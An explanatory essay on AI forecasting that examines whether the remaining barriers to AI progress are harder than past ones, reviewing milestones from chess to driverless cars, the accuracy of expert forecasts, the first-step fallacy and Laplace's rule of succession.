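# Whether the remaining barriers to AI progress are harder than the ones already broken

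## What is a barrier, and what does it mean for one to be harder than another?

In debates about AI progress, a barrier is something that a stated goal requires and that AI systems cannot do at a given date. Telling a cat from a car in a photograph was a barrier until about 2012, beating a champion at Go until 2016, and writing a coherent page of text until around 2020. Forecasters disagree about whether the remaining barriers will be overcome as quickly.

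Some forecasters expect the remaining barriers to fall because the field keeps overcoming obstacles and now has more people, money and tools. *But aren't there big obstacles to reaching superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website for a 2025 book on the dangers of AI far more capable than any human, says the field "is good at overcoming obstacles." It adds that private investment in AI was more than twenty times higher in 2025 than in 2012, and that six times as many teams were doing the research.

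Others think that researchers overcame the easy obstacles first, because they tend to work on what looks tractable, and that the remaining problems are the ones they have not been able to solve. On this view, recent successes also depended on budgets that cannot keep growing at the same rate. The two sides largely agree on the history. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they use "hard" in different senses and have different goals in mind.

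### Some basic terms

Most of the systems in question are neural networks, programs with billions of adjustable numbers that developers set by training. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run such a system. People usually describe its growth in orders of magnitude, each of which is a factor of ten. In a recorded 2025 conversation about their forecasts, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then researchers at the institute Epoch AI, discussed chess as an example. Erdil estimated that it took about five orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100,000, of combined improvement in hardware and software to bring chess programs from the level of a middling club player to that of a world champion. This combined measure is called effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms.

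A language model goes through at least two kinds of training. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage, it learns to predict a large body of text or other data. In reinforcement learning, it tries tasks, and the training procedure adjusts it according to a score based on, for example, whether its answer to a math problem was correct.

Researchers compare results using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A high score can overstate how useful a system is. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. The time horizon is a more intuitive measure. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a four-hour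 horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, though the model itself may not work for four hours. Length matters because, as the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) explains, many real jobs involve staying on track for days or weeks and correcting one's own mistakes.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, though writers set the threshold differently. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) compares models with a well-educated adult on ten broad abilities, such as reading and memory, and weights them equally. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scores 27%, and its GPT-5 (2025) scores 57%. Both score zero on one of the ten abilities, continual learning, which is the ability to keep learning from experience after training ends. The average can therefore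 rise substantially without any progress on a particular barrier.

### Three ways to measure hardness

The simplest measure of difficulty is calendar time, the number of years before somebody solves the problem, which is also what forecasts estimate. But that number also depends on how hard people try. Khoja and Hiscott suspect that leading models were weak at processing sound mainly because the large AI companies had other priorities. Their evidence is that Sesame AI, a startup making voice companions, had built far better voice models than the large companies had. If they are right, sound could have remained a barrier for years without being difficult.

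A second measure is the inputs spent on the solution: compute, money and researcher-years. This is closer to what most people mean by difficulty, and it is what Erdil tries to estimate for chess. It is also harder to observe, because a company's spending covers failed experiments and serving customers as well as the work that broke a given barrier, and there is no agreed way to divide it. The inputs can also rank problems differently, since a problem may take little compute but many researcher-years.

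Barriers can also be compared by how many new ideas they require and how large those ideas must be. Khoja and Hiscott sort advances into "business-as-usual" engineering, "standard breakthroughs" on the scale of the first reasoning models of 2024 (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering), and paradigm shifts on the scale of the pretrained transformer, the network design behind today's language models. They conclude that ordinary engineering will probably close nearly every remaining gap on their list, and that continual learning needs one standard breakthrough. These categories are useful, but sorting barriers into them means judging the size of ideas nobody has had yet, which is much harder than judging them afterwards, and some of the judgements have weak support. For example, the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance on a test of whether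 a video is physically plausible, yet Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering may be enough, because general progress tends to improve many abilities at once.

A barrier can also need a new idea without taking many years to break. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* describes a slow scenario, written in early 2025, in which the remaining barriers need breakthroughs on the scale of transformers and reasoning models, the field gets only one of those every few years, and extra money does little to speed progress. Yet many researchers seem to expect that AGI will need a large discovery and still arrive soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews. About 52% said that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, and 66% said that AGI already exists or is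 at most five years away. These percentages imply that at least 19 of the 103 gave both answers. The poll is small and no basis for a forecast, but it shows that "this needs a new idea" and "this will take a long time" are separate claims.

### Ten barriers and a growing budget

Whether we measure difficulty by calendar time or by inputs matters most when we read the historical record. Suppose that ten barriers stand between the field and its goal. The first takes 1 unit of effort to break, and each later one takes twice as much as the one before, so the tenth takes 512. The field works on one barrier at a time, puts in 1 unit of effort in its first year, and doubles its effort every year. It then breaks the first barrier in year one with 1 unit, the second in year two with 2 units, and the seventh in year seven with 64 units, a steady rate of one barrier a year even though each takes twice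 the effort of the last.

The first seven barriers fell in seven years, so someone who counted only the years would predict that the last three will fall in three more. That prediction is correct if spending keeps doubling. If spending stops growing at 64 units a year, the eighth barrier (128 units) takes 2 years, the ninth (256 units) takes 4 and the tenth (512 units) takes 8. The last three then take 14 years, twice as long as the first seven. The table also shows a milder case, in which spending growth slows to 50% a year after year seven.

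| Barrier | Cost in units | Years if spending keeps doubling | Years if spending grows by 50% a year | Years if spending stays at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eighth | 128 | 1 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Ninth | 256 | 1 | 1.4 | 4 |
| Tenth | 512 | 1 | 1.6 | 8 |
| All three | 896 | 3 | 4.2 | 14 |

A steady past pace does not show that difficulty was constant. In the example, every barrier was twice as hard as the last, and growing budgets made up the difference. A field that spent a flat 1 unit a year on barriers requiring 1 unit each would have the same seven-year record, but for that field three more years would be enough. Telling the two histories apart requires knowing how much was spent. Likewise, a slowdown may come from a flat budget rather than a sudden jump in difficulty.

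Barriers to AI progress need not fall one at a time, since a single advance may break several. Still, Erdil and Barnett have debated whether the rate at which they fell in the past can be extrapolated. Barnett observed that game playing fell in the late 2010s, language in the early 2020s, and mathematics and reasoning in the middle of the decade. If only three or four such domains are left, he said, this pattern suggests that the work will be finished in 10 to 15 years. Erdil replied that compute had grown by about nine orders of magnitude over the period in which those domains fell, and that it could not keep growing at that pace much past the end of the decade. Barnett called this a very good point. It does not settle the matter, because nobody knows how much of that compute the successes needed, but it does mean that the rate of one domain every few years was achieved while compute was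 growing rapidly.

Erdil also doubted the count of barriers. He thought people discover what an ability consists of only as AI acquires parts of it, so once an obvious weakness is gone, one that nobody had paid attention to becomes the new bottleneck. The example assumes that all ten barriers are known in advance, which may not be true of the real ones.

### Harder for which goal?

A barrier is an obstacle to a particular goal, so different goals have different barriers. A robot's inability to assemble flat-pack furniture is a barrier to automating all work, but it hardly matters for automating AI research. Leaving the goal unstated causes much confusion. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that people who discuss timelines are often "talking about different things".

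The shortest forecasts mostly concern the automation of AI research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses a series of milestones. The earliest is the Automated Coder, which its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At a later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that this milestone will likely arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Mowshowitz puts the chance somewhat below 50%. The group sets a still higher bar for AGI, which *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) equates with an AI at least as good as top human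 experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

*If Anyone Builds It* has a similar target: AI that is superintelligent or that can build slightly smarter successors until one of them is. People who use this target can admit that robotics is hard, because they expect automated researchers to deal with it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that if each advance that speeds up AI research also makes the next advance easier, decades of progress could happen in years. The report adds that experts disagree about how likely such a speed-up is.

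Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, considers a different goal, the automation of all work that people can do remotely. He gives a median of about 20 years for it and a 30% chance of its happening within 10. He also rejects the idea that AI research is a much easier target. He argues that a researcher's job is as messy and full of neglected detail as other office work, so the barriers to automating it are largely the same. If he is right, there is much less reason to hope that people can overcome a short list of barriers to automating AI research and then leave the rest to machines.

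Remote work at least has a benchmark, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. It consists of 240 projects from professional freelancers, in fields such as design, architecture and data analysis, which took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index launched in late 2025 and 16.1% about eight months later. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) cites a figure of 41.3% that Anthropic published for its own model in November 2026. Erdil said in 2025 that he would change his mind if a trustworthy test of agency, the ability to carry out plans in changing circumstances, showed a clear and rapid trend. The RLI scores are a serious candidate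 for such a trend, but the index leaves out projects that involve direct contact with clients or long-term evaluation, where agency would probably matter most.

The widest goal covers all work, including physical work, and forecasts for it differ by decades depending on how the question is worded. AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, asks some of them when to expect "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, unaided. It asks others about "full automation of labor", meaning the point when people could build machines to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that in December 2024, researchers gave even odds of reaching the first by 2042 and the second by 2098. In the previous survey, from 2023, the dates were 2047 and 2116.

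Occupations consist of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is odd, and AI Impacts does not claim to understand it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, explains the later date by saying that full automation also requires economic deployment. But the survey's definition requires only that such machines could be built. Perhaps many respondents read deployment into the question anyway, in which case part of the gap is unrelated to what AI will be able to do.

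Forecasts of economic growth explicitly include obstacles of this other kind. Erdil expected it to take roughly 35 years for the economy to grow by more than 5% a year for a couple of years, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Barnett added that he would be only 70 to 80% confident of 30% annual growth even if a system as good as humans at everything already existed and was cheap enough to run.

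## Which barriers has AI already broken, and how hard were they expected to be?

Since the 1950s, researchers have been forecasting when AI would reach particular milestones. Many of the dates have passed, so we can check those forecasts, but not yet the ones about when AI will match people at everything.

### From chess to fluent text

Chess looked hard because no program can examine every possible game. According to the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's, there are about 10^120 of them, more than the number of atoms in the known universe. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell nevertheless predicted in a 1957 lecture that a computer would be world champion within ten years. They were confident because people solve problems with rules of thumb, and they believed they had begun to write programs that did the same, as the extracts in Conversable Economist's *1957 When Machines That Think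 Learn and Create Arrived* (2020) show. The chess program they built with Cliff Shaw took more than an hour per move. In Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a contemporary recalls laughing at the prediction because he knew too much about chess.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 40 years after the lecture. Deep Blue also used rules of thumb, but its main strength was special hardware that let it search an enormous number of positions. By then the result surprised few specialists. *ComputerChess History*, written before the defeat, says Kasparov might stay ahead for a few more years but calls his defeat inevitable.

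Researchers also expected computer vision to be fairly easy. In 1966 Seymour Papert of MIT drew up a plan for summer workers to build a significant part of a visual system. Progress was then slow for more than 40 years. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered a program called AlexNet in an annual contest to label photographs. The correct label was missing from its top five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up. If Anyone Builds It treats AlexNet's win as the start of the modern AI boom. AlexNet was a convolutional neural network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. Such networks had existed since the 1980s, but by 2012 researchers had gained over a million labelled photographs and graphics processors fast enough to train a network on them.

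Go has many more possible moves per turn than chess, and it is hard to write a rule for judging who is ahead. After Deep Blue's victory, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the New York Times that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo defeated the champion Lee Sedol 19 years later, in 2016, by combining deep neural networks with tree search, a method of exploring possible sequences of moves. The combination was new, but it also needed a great deal of practice. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* puts AlphaGo's games against itself at probably a hundred million and Lee's lifetime total at about 50,000.

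Language looked harder than games because it seemed to require knowledge of the world. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge as a test of common sense. A typical item says that a trophy does not fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and asks what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase, so a program should not be able to succeed just by noticing which words tend to occur together. In a 2016 contest the best program did only somewhat better than guessing. By 2019 larger language models with extra training on similar puzzles scored around 90%, though nobody had discovered how to program common sense. Many researchers concluded that the test was easier than it had looked, which means that AI can break a barrier without acquiring the ability people thought it required.

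Fluent text followed in 2020. Chatbots had existed since the 1960s, but they mostly rearranged what the user typed, and even in 2019 language models had trouble staying coherent for long. OpenAI's GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write plausible news articles. The new idea behind it, the transformer, dated from 2017. Most of the last step was scale, since GPT-3 had nearly the same design as GPT-2, which OpenAI had released a year earlier, but was more than a hundred times as large.

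### Mathematics, software and driving

In 2021 a research group including Jacob Steinhardt released MATH, a dataset of problems from high-school competitions. Steinhardt recalls in *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022) that at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. The best score rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 50.3% at the end of June 2022. That jump came from Google's Minerva, a large language model further trained on scientific text, which wrote out its reasoning step by step and took the most common answer from many attempts. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked forecasters to predict the best score at the start of 2025, which turned out to be 94.8%. The later gains came largely from reinforcement learning.

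The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students, is much harder and requires full proofs. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. They too relied on language models that reasoned at length, with far more computation per problem than earlier systems used.

AI has only partly broken the barrier of software engineering, which is hard because it involves large codebases and long chains of dependent decisions. SWE-bench, a benchmark released in 2023, tests whether models can fix real bugs in open-source projects. The best model solved about 2% of the tasks when it came out. On SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of 500 tasks, the best score had reached 80.9% by the end of 2025. Language models, large amounts of public code, and reinforcement learning on programs that can be run and tested all contributed.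 But fixing bugs that someone else has already described is a small part of an engineer's job.

Driverless cars were slow to arrive, though people described them as nearly finished for years. In 1995 a car from Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for about 98% of a drive across the United States, while people worked the throttle and brakes. Sergey Brin of Google said in 2012 that ordinary people would be using driverless cars within five years. Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself across the country by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that Tesla would have robotaxis on the road in 2020. None of these three predictions came true on time.

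Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020. By the end of 2025 it served the public in five American metropolitan areas. General Motors' subsidiary Cruise lost its California permit in 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later. Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the passenger seat. Driverless taxis worked in selected places by the end of 2025, but no company sold a car that could drive itself everywhere. The 98% figure from 1995 helps to explain the delay. On most benchmarks 98% is close to a perfect score, but a taxi that needs a person to take over for 2% of every trip still needs a driver. Closing that gap took better sensors, detailed maps, machine learning and years of road testing.

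| Barrier | Why it looked hard, or easy | Serious work began | Broken | What broke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Too many possible games | 1950s | 1997 | Faster hardware, better search |
| Image recognition | Looked easy in 1966 | 1960s | 2012 | Labelled data and faster processors, with an older network design |
| Go | More moves than chess, no simple way to score a position | 1960s | 2016 | New mix of networks and search, massive practice |
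| Winograd schemas | Seemed to need common sense | 2011 | 2019 | Larger language models, training on similar puzzles |
| Fluent text | Seemed to need knowledge of the world | 1960s | 2020 | Transformer design, then scale |
| Competition mathematics | Long chains of exact reasoning | 2021 (MATH) | 2025 | Scale, step-by-step reasoning, reinforcement learning |
| Software engineering | Large codebases, long tasks | 1950s | Partly, from 2021 | Language models, public code, automatic tests |
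| Driverless cars | Looked nearly finished by 2012 | 1980s | Partly, from 2020 | Sensors, maps, machine learning, road testing |

The starting dates are judgement calls, and they affect how long each barrier appears to have stood. Winograd schemas and competition mathematics seem to have fallen very quickly, but we count each from the publication of a test, by which time language models were already improving. Simon and Newell described a program that searched for mathematical proofs in the same 1957 lecture. If we count from then, the mathematics barrier stood for almost 70 years, longer than chess. The table is therefore weak evidence that barriers are falling faster. It is better evidence about what causes them to fall. New ideas appear in most rows, but nearly always alongside a large increase in computation or data, and sometimes the idea had been available for decades.

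### How good were the forecasts?

Simon and Newell made three other predictions in 1957 for the following ten years: a computer would prove an important new theorem, computers would write music that critics valued, and most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs or of qualitative statements. The theorem prediction is the easiest to date. In 1996 a program settled the Robbins conjecture, an open question in algebra. A stricter judge might wait until August 2026, when, according to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), an unreleased Anthropic model made a large advance on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Depending on the judge, the prediction came true 29 or 59 years late. In a 1998 email to the philosopher William Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon said he would make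 the predictions again and called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology", which is reasonable only if the ten-year deadline is ignored.

In the early 2020s, by contrast, forecasters underestimated progress. In August 2021 Steinhardt's group ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted scores on four benchmarks. For MATH they expected 12.7% in June 2022, rising to 52% in 2025, which Steinhardt thought optimistic. The actual score in June 2022 was 50.3%, so progress expected to take four years took less than one. Forecasters also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, and the result was about 68%. They had considered scores this high very unlikely on both benchmarks.

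The contest's website limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express, which may explain part of the error. But Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, for a separate forecast of the 2026 MATH score, without that limit. The 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026. Timing made the error look slightly larger, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts fell due.

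A larger tournament in 2022 produced similar misses. Its 169 participants were subject experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* compares their answers with events up to mid-2025. The superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching Olympiad gold by the time it did, and the experts had given it 8.6%. Across that question and three benchmarks, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. A single miss proves little, but both groups underestimated progress on all four questions.

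AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers allow a broader check because they cover many tasks. In 2016 the group asked researchers when each task would become feasible, meaning that a leading laboratory could do it within a year if it tried. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey*, a 2023 analysis from the research group Rethink Priorities, compares the answers for 32 tasks with public results up to February 2023. The forecasts implied that about 9 of the tasks would be feasible by then. The analyst counted 10, with a plausible range of 7 to 15.

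The total looks excellent because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. The median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of writing good simple Python code within ten years, and the same for answering open-ended factual questions. AI did both within six and a half. Researchers expected AI to fold laundry as well as a shop employee in five and a half years and to beat the best players of the video game StarCraft in five, but it had done neither. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.21. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The researchers did only slightly better than someone who answered 50% to every question, who would have scored 0.25.

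The survey's least accurate forecast may be one that nobody could check in 2023. The Putnam competition is a notoriously difficult mathematics contest for American and Canadian undergraduates. In 2016, the median researcher gave AI a 50% chance of matching its best entrants by 2051, and only a 10% chance by 2031. In late 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 problems, well above the best human score. The company did its own grading and the model did not sit the contest, so this is not quite the feat the question describes. Still, it seems very unlikely that AI will need until 2051 to achieve that feat.

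Later surveys do not show researchers learning quickly from such results. A commenter on the 2023 analysis pointed out that ChatGPT performed some tasks only a few months after respondents in 2022 had placed them about five years away. Grace and colleagues compared forecasts for 18 tasks with those in the 2016 survey and found that the expected dates had moved later for 15. The date for automating truck driving had also moved later, while the date for automating AI researchers had moved earlier. Researchers seem to have noticed that progress on physical work was slow, but many had not noticed how much language models had improved.

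Some prominent sceptics made the same mistake about scale. In a March 2022 essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued that larger networks might already be bringing diminishing returns. He also argued that reliable reasoning would need a combination of neural networks and symbolic methods, which manipulate explicit rules. The jump on MATH came less than four months later, and GPT-4 arrived a year after the essay. The title was wrong about what scaling could still achieve, though the essay is harder to score than a numerical forecast because Marcus named no date or test. His complaint that the models were unreliable held up better, since later models still produced invented facts. Some of the strongest mathematical work now does use a symbolic tool. Researchers checked the 2026 result on the Riemann hypothesis with Lean, a program that verifies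 every step of a proof.

By 2025 the errors were smaller and no longer ran in one direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews predictions that 421 people made around the start of that year. The group was unusual in that half of them expected AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030. They underestimated results in professional cybersecurity contests (62% predicted, 82% achieved) and simple computer use (60% predicted, 72.6% achieved), but overestimated the best score on SWE-bench Verified (88% predicted, 80.9% achieved). They also underestimated the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, predicting $16 billion when it reached $30.4 billion.

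Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held down the SWE-bench Verified score, but OpenAI's February 2026 audit of the benchmark makes that explanation more plausible. The audit found that at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that had not memorized the expected answers could hardly have reached 88%. The forecasters may have judged the models' abilities correctly but failed to account for the faulty tests.

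Some individual forecasts for 2025 were far too bold. *2025 in AI predictions* lists Musk's claim that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human" within the year, and rates it mostly false. Another forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar award. No model did so in 2025, but in September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, the subject of one of the seven. Gusev and Bernal Neira note that the proof covers versions of the problem in which an outside force drives the fluid, and that independent review was incomplete when they wrote. If the proof holds up, the forecast was off by less than a year.

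Cautious forecasts have also been wrong. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster reviews ten predictions she made in mid-January. By early March, her forecast of AI's time horizon on software tasks already seemed clearly too low. She had also predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. She later thought this prediction had failed too, but on a closer look the case was more ambiguous.

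### Is there a pattern in the errors?

A common explanation is that forecasters underestimate progress on tasks a computer can score and overestimate it on tasks in the physical world. There is good reason to expect this, because a model can practise millions of times at little cost if a computer can check its answers, whereas a robot learning to fold laundry has to practise on real shirts. The explanation fits the forecasts that were too low for mathematics, exam questions and cybersecurity, and those that were too high for laundry and driving. Forecasters have also been too optimistic about physical technology outside AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

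There are important exceptions, though. Chess is about as easy to score as a task can be, but Simon and Newell's forecast was 30 years too early. Fluent writing is hard to score automatically, but it arrived sooner than most people expected. In Steinhardt's contest, progress was slower than forecast on only one benchmark, adversarial CIFAR-10, which a computer scores. It measures whether a program still recognizes small pictures after someone has altered them slightly to fool it.

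Some of these exceptions also depend on how hard people tried and how often a system is allowed to fail. In 2016 researchers gave a 90% chance that AI would beat the best humans within six years at Angry Birds, a simple game about knocking down towers with a catapult. No AI had publicly done so by 2023, most likely because no major laboratory seriously tried. Other tasks leave little room for failure. A score of 50% on MATH was celebrated, but a car that handles only half of all junctions is worthless, and an image classifier that an opponent can fool at will is not much better. Forecasters were too optimistic about both driving and adversarial images, which have little else in common.

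These explanations overlap, and there are too few independent cases to separate them. The misses on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad largely share one cause, which is that general-purpose language models improved faster than people thought possible. Somebody who underestimated those models in 2021 would have been wrong about all three. Forecasters can also overcorrect. On the Metaculus question *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the median forecast for one date was 76.3% and the result was 69.6%.

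In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. This was partly because many of the questions concerned rare events or things that change slowly. Extending a trend also works only when there is enough past data to show one. In 2021, forecasters predicting scores on MATH had results from only a couple of models, all very low, with no sign that the score would pass 50% within a year.

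## Does a record of broken barriers tell us that the next ones will break?

On If Anyone Builds It, the website that accompanies their book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if obstacles to superintelligence remain, researchers will probably overcome them. They point out that researchers have already overcome the obstacles to recognizing images, playing Go and writing fluent text. Far more people also work on AI now than in 2012, and the major conferences are nine to ten times larger.

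They write that "it isn't clear" whether big obstacles remain. The field may need another idea as large as the one behind AlexNet, or it may need none, and they don't estimate how long the work would take. They mainly use the record to answer people who laugh at the latest failure. In July 2025, AI systems were bad at long-term memory and consistent planning, and they struggled with the video game Pokémon. But AI systems struggled to talk coherently in 2019, they point out, and solving that did not take twenty years.

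That is a fair answer to someone who thinks a weakness today must last for decades. It gives less support to "probably", because we can't learn how often failures end quickly from a few that did.

### The first-step fallacy

The classic objection is older than any of these successes. In 1952 the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his time on machine translation. Seven years later, his *Report on the State of Machine Translation* (Bar Hillel, 1959) reviewed what had become a busy field. Programs were turning Russian, German and French texts into rough English that an expert could often use, and many researchers felt that a finished system was close. Bar-Hillel thought they were under an illusion, because the problems they had solved were "indeed many but just the simplest ones" and the few that remained were very hard.

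Translation researchers could also have pointed to their growing numbers. Bar-Hillel estimated that the field had grown from about three full-time workers in 1952 to between 200 and 250 at the end of 1958, and that annual spending had risen from about $10,000 to $3 million. In relative terms, this was much faster than the growth of AI research between 2012 and 2025, but good automatic translation still took decades. A conference paper from the mid-1990s was titled *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (Macklovitch, 1996).

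But Bar-Hillel (1960) went further and claimed to have proved that fully automatic, high-quality translation was not feasible. His example was the sentence "The box was in the pen." A human reader knows that the pen is a playpen, because boxes do not fit inside writing pens, but a computer had no such knowledge. His colleagues first asked why they could not give the machine that knowledge. Nobody knew how then, but language models now learn a great deal of it by predicting text, and they handle sentences like this one easily. The remaining problems were much harder than the solved ones, as Bar-Hillel had argued, but they were not insoluble.

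He also coined the term "first-step fallacy", which the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus popularized. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes Dreyfus's definition of the fallacy as the claim that researchers have been "inching along a continuum" towards AI ever since they began, so that any improvement to a program, however trivial, counts as progress. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the Moon.

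Mitchell, a computer scientist, thinks people have repeatedly mistaken advances in fairly narrow areas for steps towards general intelligence, as they did with Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson and GPT-3. She also points out that the field went from high hopes and generous funding to disappointment in the 1970s and again in the late 1980s. When she finished her doctorate in 1990, someone advised her to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

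The roboticist Rodney Brooks gives a longer version of the Moon comparison in *An Analogy For The State Of AI*. He likens early AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning to the engine that made powered flight possible. He expects current AI to change the world, as aircraft did. But work on aircraft would never have taken anyone to the Moon, because that required rockets, which work on different principles. He adds that two hundred years ago nobody could have said whether chemical rockets would be powerful enough, and that we know equally little about what human-level intelligence will require. Brooks admits that he held this view before he looked for an analogy to fit it.

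These comparisons are persuasive because we already know that the Moon is far away, that trees have tops, and that wings need air. Nobody knows whether today's AI methods have a similar limit, so the analogies show how an argument from past success could fail, but they aren't evidence that this one does. One of Brooks's readers replied that there is only empty space between the Earth and the Moon, whereas there are many useful systems to build between today's AI and human-level AI. Researchers can test each one and learn from it.

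*Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) gave evidence of early success followed by sudden difficulty in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition. The chess program that Newell, Shaw and Simon had confidently announced, for instance, lost to a ten-year-old beginner in 1960. Dreyfus concluded that intelligent activities belong to separate kinds rather than lying on a continuum, and that digital computers cannot handle some of those kinds. He placed chess and Go in a group where computers could make only a little progress, and the translation of natural language in a group where they could make none. Digital computers have since done all three well. Dreyfus described the stagnation of his own time accurately, but extrapolating from past failures was no safer than extrapolating from past successes.

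Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied more specifically to Mitchell. He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as StarCraft, and tasks with very little. But he thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, because it could pick up a new task from a few examples. Mitchell had also stressed Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Ngo pointed out that the paradox also suggests mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did.

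One could object that chess and Go are finite games, while mathematics has no fixed set of moves. In mathematics, at least, later results have supported Ngo's view. The systems that reached Olympiad gold in 2025 were language models, as GPT-3 was, so GPT-3 turned out to be a step towards something much more general than writing plausible text. People still dispute whether it was a step towards AGI.

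### Putting a number on the record

If all barriers were alike, we could use an 18th-century formula to estimate from the record how likely the next one is to break. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that each day is a trial with the same unknown probability of success, and that every value of that probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely before the first trial. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is then (s + 1) / (n + 2). Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that the added 1 and 2 come from counting one imaginary success and one imaginary failure before the real trials. These additions keep the formula from giving certainty after a short run of successes.

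If we count all eight barriers from chess to driverless cars as broken, Laplace's rule of succession gives the next barrier a 90% chance of breaking. If we count software engineering and driving as failures, because AI has only partly mastered them, the chance drops to 70%.

The probability also drops if the goal requires breaking more than one further barrier. After eight successes in eight trials, the chance that the next three barriers all break is 9/10 × 10/11 × 11/12, which is 75%. For the next ten it is 9/19, or about 47%, so even someone who accepts Laplace's assumptions and the most generous reading of the record should slightly doubt that all ten will break.

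A bigger difficulty is that these percentages have no deadline. If success means that a barrier falls eventually, no barrier can count as a failure, since one that stands in 2026 may fall in 2060. Suppose instead that success means AI broke the barrier within 20 years of the start of serious work. Then only two of the eight qualify, Winograd schemas and competition mathematics, and Laplace's rule gives 3/10, or 30%. Mathematics qualifies only if we date the start of serious work on it to 2021 rather than 1957, and with the earlier date the figure drops to 20%.

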